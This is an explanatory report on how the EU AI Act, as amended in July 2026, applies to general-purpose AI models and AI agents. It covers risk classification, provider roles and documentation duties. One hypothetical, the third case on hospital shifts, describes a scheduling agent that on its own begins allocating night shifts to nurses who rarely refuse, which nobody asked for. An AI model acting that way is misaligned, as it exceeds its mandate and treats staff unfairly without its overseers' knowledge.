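# Compliance evidence for general-purpose AI and AI agents under the EU AI Act

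## What does the AI Act regulate, and which rules apply now?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended it, mainly to postpone its heaviest obligations. Much of the guidance in circulation predates that change and gives dates that no longer apply.

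According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as the large language models behind chatbots, by their capabilities. It sorts systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, may be sold but require most of the paperwork. Chatbots and systems that generate content are subject to duties to inform people. The Act places almost no requirements on the remaining systems.

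The European Commission estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this unregulated remainder makes up 85% of AI systems. The estimate dates from the preparation of the 2021 proposal, before legislators added a chapter on GPAI models, so it is a poor guide to how many of today's products fall outside the Act's rules. The Commission also slightly overstates the point when it describes these systems as free of any requirement, because Article 4 obliges the providers and deployers of every AI system to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way.

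### A product-safety law

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems in the same way the EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set requirements in general terms. Before selling a product, the manufacturer shows that it meets those requirements and puts a CE marking on it. The manufacturer keeps the proof on file, and authorities check afterwards.

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems are in Chapter III, Section 2, and cover matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The provider, roughly the manufacturer, carries out a conformity assessment to show whether the system meets them. Some providers may do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to test and certify. The provider records the result in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires it to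 draw up so as to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies". A collection of design notes would probably not be enough, because the provider has to connect each requirement to the evidence that the system meets it. Once the system is in use, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems, can ask to see the documentation.

The assessment measures the system against its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A provider can therefore have more to prove if it promises more on a sales page than the technical documentation covers.

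These rules suit products that are finished when they leave the factory. Software built on another company's model often changes after release because the supplier replaces the model or the customer connects new tools, which leaves the technical file describing an earlier version.

GPAI models do not have to pass a conformity assessment before sale, because the Act defines conformity assessment and CE marking only for AI systems. Their providers draw up documentation instead. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists Annex XI, which sets out the contents of the model's technical documentation, and Annex XII, which sets out the information for companies that build the model into their own systems.

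### Models, systems and roles

Suppose a software company in Utrecht buys access to a language model from a developer in California and builds a recruitment agent on it. The agent reads applications, checks managers' calendars, ranks the candidates and writes to them. The company sells the agent to a hospital.

The definitions that apply to this chain are in Article 3, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The July 2026 amendments barely changed them. The language model is a GPAI model because it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. The most capable of these models count as systemic-risk models, and their providers have extra duties.

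The recruitment agent is an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. The deciding criterion is inference, which need not come from machine learning. In its answers to frequent questions, the Commission includes expert systems that reason from rules written by people, so an enterprise may own AI systems that nobody there calls AI. The Commission has also issued separate guidance, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

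If the Utrecht company had built a general office assistant on the same model, the assistant would be a GPAI system, meaning an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can itself serve many purposes. The recruitment agent has a narrower purpose, so it is an ordinary AI system even though it is built on a GPAI model.

A provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Californian developer is the provider of the model and the Utrecht company is the provider of the system. Charging nothing makes no difference. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. (The chain may also contain an importer, who brings a foreign company's system onto the Union market, or a distributor, who passes a system on.)

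Under the Act, a company can be a deployer of an AI system but not of a model, so buying access to the model does not make the Utrecht company its deployer. A company can also be both provider and deployer of the same system. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, so if the Utrecht company also uses the agent to hire its own staff, it holds both roles and needs the records for each.

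### Where AI agents fit

The Act does not define "AI agent". The term commonly means an AI system that plans steps, calls tools and acts on its surroundings with little human approval for each step. The main official statement on agents is *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of the European Commission's help desk for companies. The Commission notes there that people use the term inconsistently and broadly agree only that an agent can process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls (requests to other software).

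The Commission argues that an agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and, because it will usually have some form of interface, will also be an AI system. It concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents" and that the rules on systems and the rules on models both apply. Among the rules on systems, it singles out the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. For models, a high level of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate a model as a systemic-risk model.

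The argument that the Act covers AI agents is convincing. The definition of an AI system already includes "varying levels of autonomy", so a company would struggle to avoid the Act by arguing that its product acts on its own. But a help page does not bind courts, and the Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage". Even if the Act covers agents, that does not settle what the intended purpose is when a user gives an agent an open-ended task, or whether five agents sharing a job are one system or five.

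The July 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining it. The term appears in the new Annex XIV, whose codes specify which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another already covers systems based on GPAI models, which include most agents, so it is unclear which code applies to a typical agent.

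### The timetable after the July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The legislators signed it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply. The dates below follow the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

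| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on what people must learn about AI they deal with; enforcement of the rules on GPAI models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; the Article 50(2) duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
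| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices |

Providers of GPAI models had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The newest rule in force is the ninth prohibition, which EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported on the day it took effect.

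Legislators postponed the high-risk dates because the means of proving compliance were not ready. The recitals of the amending Regulation cite late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities and assessment procedures, which together made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. According to the European Parliament's research note, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without standards, each provider has to decide for itself what counts as adequate risk management or human oversight, and then defend that decision.

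The European Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The legislators dropped this condition and fixed the start dates at the maximum delays. Enterprises can now plan around known dates, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again.

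The amendments did not remove any rules already in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes this point about the prohibitions and the duties on GPAI models. For the Utrecht company in December 2026, the prohibitions, the literacy duty and Article 50 all apply, while the high-risk rules for recruitment are still a year away. If the Californian model went on sale before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply with the GPAI duties, so the documentation the company wants may not exist yet.

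If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules for it start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the new starting dates in one answer, but another answer still applies the exemption to systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the old date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the text of the Act.

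### Three kinds of record

Assurance evidence consists of records that let someone outside the team, such as an auditor, customer or regulator, check a claim of compliance. Enterprises that start collecting it soon encounter long checklists, which tend to mix records with quite different legal standing.

The Act names some records, including the documentation of a GPAI model and the technical documentation of a high-risk system, for which Annex IV sets the minimum content. A provider who concludes that its system falls under an exception from the high-risk category must document that assessment before sale, and a national authority may ask for it. The enterprise has little choice about whether to write these records and limited choice about what goes in them. Failing to produce one is a breach, even if the product is harmless.

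Other duties do not explicitly require records, but a company can hardly prove that it has met them without keeping some. Article 4 is the clearest example. As amended, it requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support" AI literacy. They need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual, and the article does not explicitly require documentation. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, concludes that in practice companies should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify each person's competence. That seems right, because an authority that asks what measures a company took will want evidence beyond the company's own account.

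The ninth prohibition makes heavier demands of this sort. A company whose product can generate realistic images of people, but is not meant to generate intimate ones, may need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against that use. According to a recital of the amending Regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Article 5 does not require a test report, but it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without test results, a record of the version tested, and a log of user-reported misuse and its responses. The provider can choose the form of the evidence but bears the risk that an authority finds it insufficient.

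Customers and auditors also ask for records that the Act does not require, such as a completed security questionnaire or the name of a responsible AI officer. The European Commission has told companies that the Act requires no AI officer and no particular internal governance, and that the literacy duty requires no external training or certification. Its one qualification is that providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what. A customer may still require these things in a contract, in which case a supplier who fails to provide them breaches the contract but not the Act.

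As of December 2026, mostly model providers have to keep the records the Act names, because the rules that require such records for high-risk systems don't apply until 2027 and 2028. For now, a company that builds or uses agents is mainly subject to Articles 4, 5 and 50, and has to decide for itself what evidence to keep under them.

A record that is optional now can also become legally required later. Today, if the Utrecht company wants test access or a list of known failures that goes beyond Annex XII, it has to negotiate with its Californian supplier. From 2 December 2027, if the agent is high-risk, Article 25 will require the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the Utrecht company needs to comply.

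## When is an AI agent high-risk, and who is its provider?

Most of the records the Act requires for an AI system depend on how the provider itself classifies the system before it goes on the market. Article 6 sets the test, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces it and Annex III as amended in July 2026. An agent can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1) and Annex I) or because of the use its provider intends for it (Article 6(2) and Annex III). Article 6(3) contains an exception for some Annex III systems.

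The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on the test. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the adoption date. The Commission had not published a final version by early December.

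Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably still use them as a benchmark, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The draft's dates may be unreliable, since its account of the transitional rules still uses the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for systems already on the market.

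### Agents in regulated products

An agent is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patient records can meet both conditions if its intended purpose makes it a medical device.

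The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarify that software serving only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider whose agent optimises the energy use of a hospital's lifts can therefore rely on this exclusion only after working out what happens when the agent fails, and would do well to keep that analysis. If a product needs outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference, that assessment no longer counts towards the second condition.

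The amendments also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, so most of the obligations on the provider of an agent that steers a factory robot come from machinery law. Guidance from before July 2026 often places machinery in Section A, alongside medical devices.

### Agents for listed uses

Most enterprise agents are not part of a regulated product, so they are high-risk only if their intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. As BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* emphasises, an AI tool is not high-risk merely because an HR department uses it.

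The employment list is broad, though. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the Utrecht company's recruitment agent. Point 4(b) covers decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work, performance monitoring, and task allocation "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Under some other entries, small differences in what an agent does determine whether it is high-risk. An agent that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores only companies from their balance sheets is not, and neither is one that detects financial fraud.

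Adding a human to the process does not change an AI system's risk class. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which a provider intends a system, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A recruitment agent is still intended for recruitment even if a manager must approve its rankings. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, similarly tells employers that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

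An agent's autonomy does not affect its risk class. It matters only when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, because Article 7 then requires the Commission to consider how autonomously such systems act and whether a human can override them. The Commission reviews Annex III every year, so an agent's classification can become out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

### The exception for minor tasks

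An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It qualifies for this exemption if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Example that can qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring, ranking, or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
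| Improving a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality assurance | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the individual case |

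The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rejects any separate assessment of risk. The provider of a ranking tool cannot claim the exception by showing that the tool is accurate and fair, because ranking meets none of the four conditions. If a system does meet a condition, its provider need not prove that no risk remains, but the Commission says each condition must be read in light of the rule against materially influencing decisions.

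The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting or judging something about them is. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. One of the Commission's examples is a system that checks recruitment decisions for deviations from past patterns. Such a system could qualify for the exception, but this one does not because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

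This limit probably rules out the exception for most agents that do substantial work on job applications. An agent profiles a candidate when it estimates how well they fit the job, but not when it only copies dates and qualifications into a form.

The Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so splitting the work among several agents does not help a provider avoid high-risk classification. The Commission explicitly extends this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". If one agent extracts qualifications, another compares them with the vacancy and a third writes to the rejected candidates, the provider has to classify all three as one system, even though the extraction agent might have been exempt on its own.

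The draft is inconsistent about how far this principle extends. In one paragraph, the Commission applies it to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and leaves the exception open to functions that are genuinely separable. In a later paragraph, it withholds the exception from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning purpose. Read literally, the later paragraph would deny the exception to a duplicate-file checker simply because an agent calls it. The narrower version is more convincing because Article 6(3) refers to tasks and influence, not interconnection, but the final guidelines should settle the point.

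A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The July 2026 amendments kept both duties and only removed two items from the information the provider must register.

According to the draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. If a market surveillance authority disagrees, it can order the provider to bring the system into compliance. It can also fine the provider if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

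### Why a general assistant is hard to classify

The Act determines whether a system is high-risk under Annex III by the purpose its provider describes. The European Commission acknowledges that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes no listed use. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk even before anyone has used it that way. This test works well enough for a product with one purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general office assistant, because its maker may advertise it for any kind of work without mentioning recruitment or credit.

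The general part of the European Commission's draft sets a low threshold for classifying such systems as high-risk. If the provider presents the assistant as broadly applicable and its materials "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. DLA Piper (2026) calls this approach effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard for providers to rebut.

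A low threshold is reasonable because the provider writes the sales material and profits from its breadth. If vague marketing kept a product out of the high-risk class, providers would have an incentive to advertise a general assistant rather than a recruitment tool, even though a rejected applicant suffers the same harm from either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took a similar position before the draft appeared. It argues that providers should consider what deployers will use their agents for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The provider of a general agent platform should then either exclude sensitive uses through both contract terms and technical restrictions, or design for the strictest rules it can foresee.

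The case for a high threshold rests mainly on the text of the Act. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a provider that has not mentioned recruitment has arguably not specified it. It has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the draft preserves this distinction, yet the Commission also uses foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose is. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk and become so when someone else changes their purpose. Under the Commission's reading, that provision would apply only to assistants whose makers had carefully excluded every listed use.

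The practical burden is another reason not to treat an assistant as high-risk by default. The assistant would have to meet the requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and many other uses at once, and its provider could hardly test it for all of them.

The dispute matters little for many products. DLA Piper observes that many providers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for HR, recruitment or public-sector decisions, which makes those uses part of the intended purpose on either view. It also matters little where a provider clearly and consistently excludes the listed uses. The dispute mainly concerns assistants sold for general work whose providers neither promote nor exclude those uses. For these assistants, the high threshold fits the wording of the Act better, but a provider that relies on it should expect an authority to start from the Commission's view.

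### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that buys an AI system usually becomes its deployer, with lighter duties than the provider. Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces in its amended form, lists the exceptions. Under point (a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If the hospital runs the Utrecht company's agent under its own brand, it risks becoming the provider of a recruitment system it did not build. A contract between the two can allocate the obligations differently.

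Point (c) concerns systems that were not high-risk when the company obtained them. A company that modifies the intended purpose of such a system, so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. No change to the software is necessary. (Point (b) covers substantial modification of a system that was high-risk already.)

The earlier provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new one by supplying documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The July 2026 amendments made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine, but Article 25 will apply only when the other high-risk rules do, which is December 2027 for Annex III systems. The duty does not apply if the earlier provider made it clear that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer who ignores this exclusion takes on all the duties of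 a provider, with no right under this provision to the documents needed to fulfil them. A clear exclusion also helps to keep an assistant out of the high-risk class, which benefits its maker.

### Three cases

Suppose the Utrecht company had built its recruiting tool on a finished general assistant instead of directly on a language model. It adds instructions for ranking applicants, connects the assistant to managers' calendars and sells the result under its own name. The tool is high-risk under point 4(a). The exception does not apply, because ranking candidates is neither procedural nor preparatory and involves profiling.

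The Utrecht company is also clearly the provider. If the assistant was not high-risk before, Article 25(1)(c) applies because the company has changed the assistant's purpose. If the assistant was already high-risk because of broad marketing, Article 25(1)(a) applies because the company has put its own name on it. The hospital that buys the tool and uses it as instructed is a deployer.

The answer is much less clear if the hospital gives the general assistant to all its staff and the HR department starts using it to summarise CVs. It depends first on whether the assistant's intended purpose already includes this use. If the maker's website shows a recruiter summarising CVs with the assistant, it does. The hospital is then the deployer, and the maker should have classified the system as high-risk unless the summaries fall under the exception. If the maker has said nothing about this use, the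 answer depends on the disputed threshold.

If the maker has excluded recruitment, it is unclear whether the hospital modifies the assistant's intended purpose merely by using it for recruitment. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's materials, which a customer cannot rewrite, so using the assistant against its instructions is arguably misuse that leaves its purpose unchanged. But on that reading, no company would be responsible as provider for a use that the hospital chose and organised, and Article 25(1)(c) would have little effect on customers who use systems internally.

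A sensible test would be whether the organisation has adopted the use. An HR department has probably changed the assistant's purpose if it writes a standard prompt, connects the assistant to its applicant database and tells recruiters to use it, but a recruiter who pastes in one CV against company policy probably has not. The Act does not explicitly set out this test, and the European Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

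Whether a summarising tool is high-risk also depends on the kind of summary it produces. Putting each applicant's qualifications and employment dates into a standard format could be a narrow procedural task. A summary that calls one applicant a strong communicator and another a risky hire evaluates them, which is profiling. Many real summaries fall in between, because a model that shortens four pages to five lines has to select what a recruiter will read. The Commission refuses to exempt systems that label material as more or less useful, which suggests it would be suspicious of such selection.

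If the summaries qualify for the exception, the assistant never becomes high-risk, so the hospital does not become its provider under Article 25(1)(c). Article 6(4) then does not require the hospital to document why the exception applies, because that duty falls only on providers. The hospital would still be wise to write an assessment, since its position depends entirely on the exception applying and it would otherwise have little evidence that it does.

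In the third case, the hospital has an agent that fills vacant shifts by messaging nurses and keeps notes on their replies. After some weeks, it offers the unpopular night shifts first to nurses who rarely refuse. Neither the hospital nor the agent's maker asked for this, but the agent is now allocating tasks based on individual behaviour, a use listed in point 4(b).

On the ordinary reading of Article 6, the agent is not high-risk, because classification depends on what the provider intends and happens before the system goes on the market. Someone who favours a low threshold would reply that the maker of an agent with a memory and access to staff records could easily have foreseen the result. The Commission's draft supports that argument for a broadly marketed agent.

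The hospital's position changes once it notices the pattern. If it stops the agent from using the notes, it can reasonably say that it never intended the use. If it leaves the agent running because shifts are filling faster, it has arguably adopted the new purpose and could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A hospital with such an agent would therefore have to restrict it or stop using it, and the date the hospital discovered the drift would be important evidence.

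### Actions matter more than architecture

All three cases could involve the same software. Nannini and colleagues illustrate this with nine common categories of agent, most of which are built as a language model that calls tools. They argue that which rules apply depends on the domain an agent works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, whereas one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to Article 50's duties to inform people. The table shows their nine categories with some of the typical actions they list, and adds for each an action that could make the agent high-risk under the amended Act.

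| Category | Typical actions | Action that could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answering queries, processing refunds | Assessing a customer's creditworthiness |
| HR and recruitment | Scheduling interviews, drafting emails | Screening CVs or ranking candidates |
| Coding | Writing, testing and deploying code | Assigning work to developers by their past behaviour |
| Finance and accounting | Processing invoices, reconciling accounts | Scoring a person's credit |
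| Sales and marketing | Qualifying leads, managing campaigns | Targeting job advertisements |
| Research | Searching and summarising documents | Researching facts and law for a court |
| IT operations | Restarting services, installing patches | Acting as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Scheduling, summarising records | Suggesting diagnoses, if the agent is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
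| Personal assistant | Drafting replies, booking travel | Comparing job applicants for a manager |

The paper treats only HR and healthcare agents as high-risk from the outset. This is too broad for healthcare, because an agent that only books appointments is unlikely to be a medical device. An agent in the other seven categories can change risk class when a user gives it a new task or an administrator connects it to another database.

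The legal test, however, is the agent's intended purpose, not the actions it can take. An agent with access to the HR database can rank employees, but that does not show that anyone intends it to. A list of its possible actions is more useful for checking the stated purpose. If the instructions describe an agent as a scheduling tool but it can read performance reviews, the provider needs to explain why or remove the access.

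### The records this step produces

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The Act requires no such inventory of enterprises in general, but a company without one would probably not notice the CV summaries or the night shifts. For each agent, an entry would record:

- who supplies it, under whose name it runs, and which model it uses
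- which tools and databases it can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them
- what each department uses it for, including uses that nobody approved
- whose applications, work, credit or benefits its output may affect

A company that fills in the inventory only from purchase orders will miss what staff do with what it bought. It also needs to ask departments about actual use and check their answers against the agent's permissions. Even then, the inventory only shows what the company knew on a particular date, so each entry needs a date and an owner.

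The classification memo applies Article 6 to one entry. Article 6(4) requires it only from a provider that relies on the exception, but a short memo is also worth writing for an agent that seems to fall outside Annex III altogether, because an authority may disagree. The memo should cover the four points in the Commission's draft and state which versions of the agent and the guidelines it is based on. Copies of the sales pages and instructions from the same date should be kept with it, since they are part of the evidence of intended purpose and companies change them often. A customer's memo should also explain why the customer believes it has not become the provider. The Commission encourages customers to check the EU database for suppliers that have relied on the exception.

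A memo proves that someone reasoned about the classification, but an authority can still reject the reasoning. Some memos will give reasons that don't justify an exemption, such as exempting a ranking tool only because a manager approves the result.

Use restrictions support the memo's conclusion. To keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class, its provider has to exclude the listed uses clearly and consistently in its instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. A company that uses the assistant needs an internal rule telling staff which uses to avoid, preferably backed by a technical block, such as denying the assistant access to the applicant database. Test results or saved settings can show that the block works. A written ban alone is weak evidence, and if the inventory shows that HR has ignored it for months, the ban is mainly evidence that the company knew about the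 risk.

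## What must model providers document, and what reaches their customers?

A company's inventory should show which model each of its agents runs on. Article 53 largely determines how much the company can find out about that model, because it obliges providers of GPAI models to prepare four records. The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026. Customers are entitled to a much less detailed file than the one authorities can demand.

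### The four records in Article 53

The most detailed record is the model's technical documentation, which covers how the provider trained, tested and evaluated the model, and the results. The provider must keep it up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises GPAI models. Customers have no right to see it. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, design choices and the reasons for them, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider supplies these "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer may write a shorter file.

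The Act is unclear about whether every model provider must document test results. Article 53 mentions them for every model, but Annex XI itemises them only in its section on systemic-risk models. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, finds a significant number of unclear and contradictory points in the rules for model providers. The better reading on test results is that every provider has to record them, because the annex only sets a minimum. Providers of less capable models probably have more freedom over the level of detail.

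The second record is the information for downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on the model. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. The model provider may protect its trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits and the acceptable use policy
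- its release date, distribution methods, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and which software versions are relevant
- the tools and instructions needed for integration, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider curated them

Article 53 requires model providers to give this information to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so the Utrecht company from the earlier examples can ask the Californian developer for it before signing a contract. The hospital that buys the finished recruitment agent cannot ask for it, because it only uses the agent. It has to get its information from the Utrecht company.

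The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from having their works mined for data. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish this policy.

The fourth record is a public summary of the content used to train the model. Providers must use the AI Office's template, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The summary may help customers worried about copyright or personal data in the training material, but it is not meant to show how well the model works.

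A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 54, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy available to authorities for 10 years after the model goes on the market. If it has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Californian developer's representative therefore holds the file in the EU, but the Utrecht company still has no right to read it.

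### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from the first two records. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. A downloadable model does not qualify if its licence forbids modification, and probably does not qualify if the licence bans commercial use.

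Providers that qualify for the exemption still need a copyright policy and a public training summary, but they do not need an authorised representative. The exemption never applies to systemic-risk models.

If the Utrecht company switches to an exempt model, it loses its right to the Annex XII information, but it can run the model on its own servers, test it as much as it likes and keep the same version for years. Its duties as the provider of a recruitment agent stay the same, so it will have to find out for itself much of what a commercial supplier might have told it.

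### The Code of Practice and its documentation form

The GPAI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern Article 53, and its safety and security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models.

AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a plain-text copy of the first chapter. Signatories promise to have documented everything in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They can fill in the form or record the same information in another format. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* indicates who may receive each item. The table shows the main items.

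| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, general architecture, use policy, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means, hardware and software needed for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
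| How the provider obtained and selected data, and its measures to detect bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training computation | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

The form has no field for test results, error rates or known failures. If Article 53 requires every provider to record its evaluation results, a completed form is not a complete technical file. The form also recommends short descriptions, with 20 words on the architecture, 200 on intended uses and up to 300 on the kinds of system into which a customer can or should not integrate the model. A provider needs to describe only the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, not both.

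Some of the omissions matter to the Utrecht company. Its agent ranks job applicants, but under the form only authorities receive the description of measures to detect bias in the training data. Annex XII does not expressly require providers to give customers that description either. Annex XII does list the number of parameters, but the form gives customers only a range, the highest being "more than one trillion". Few customers will need a more precise figure.

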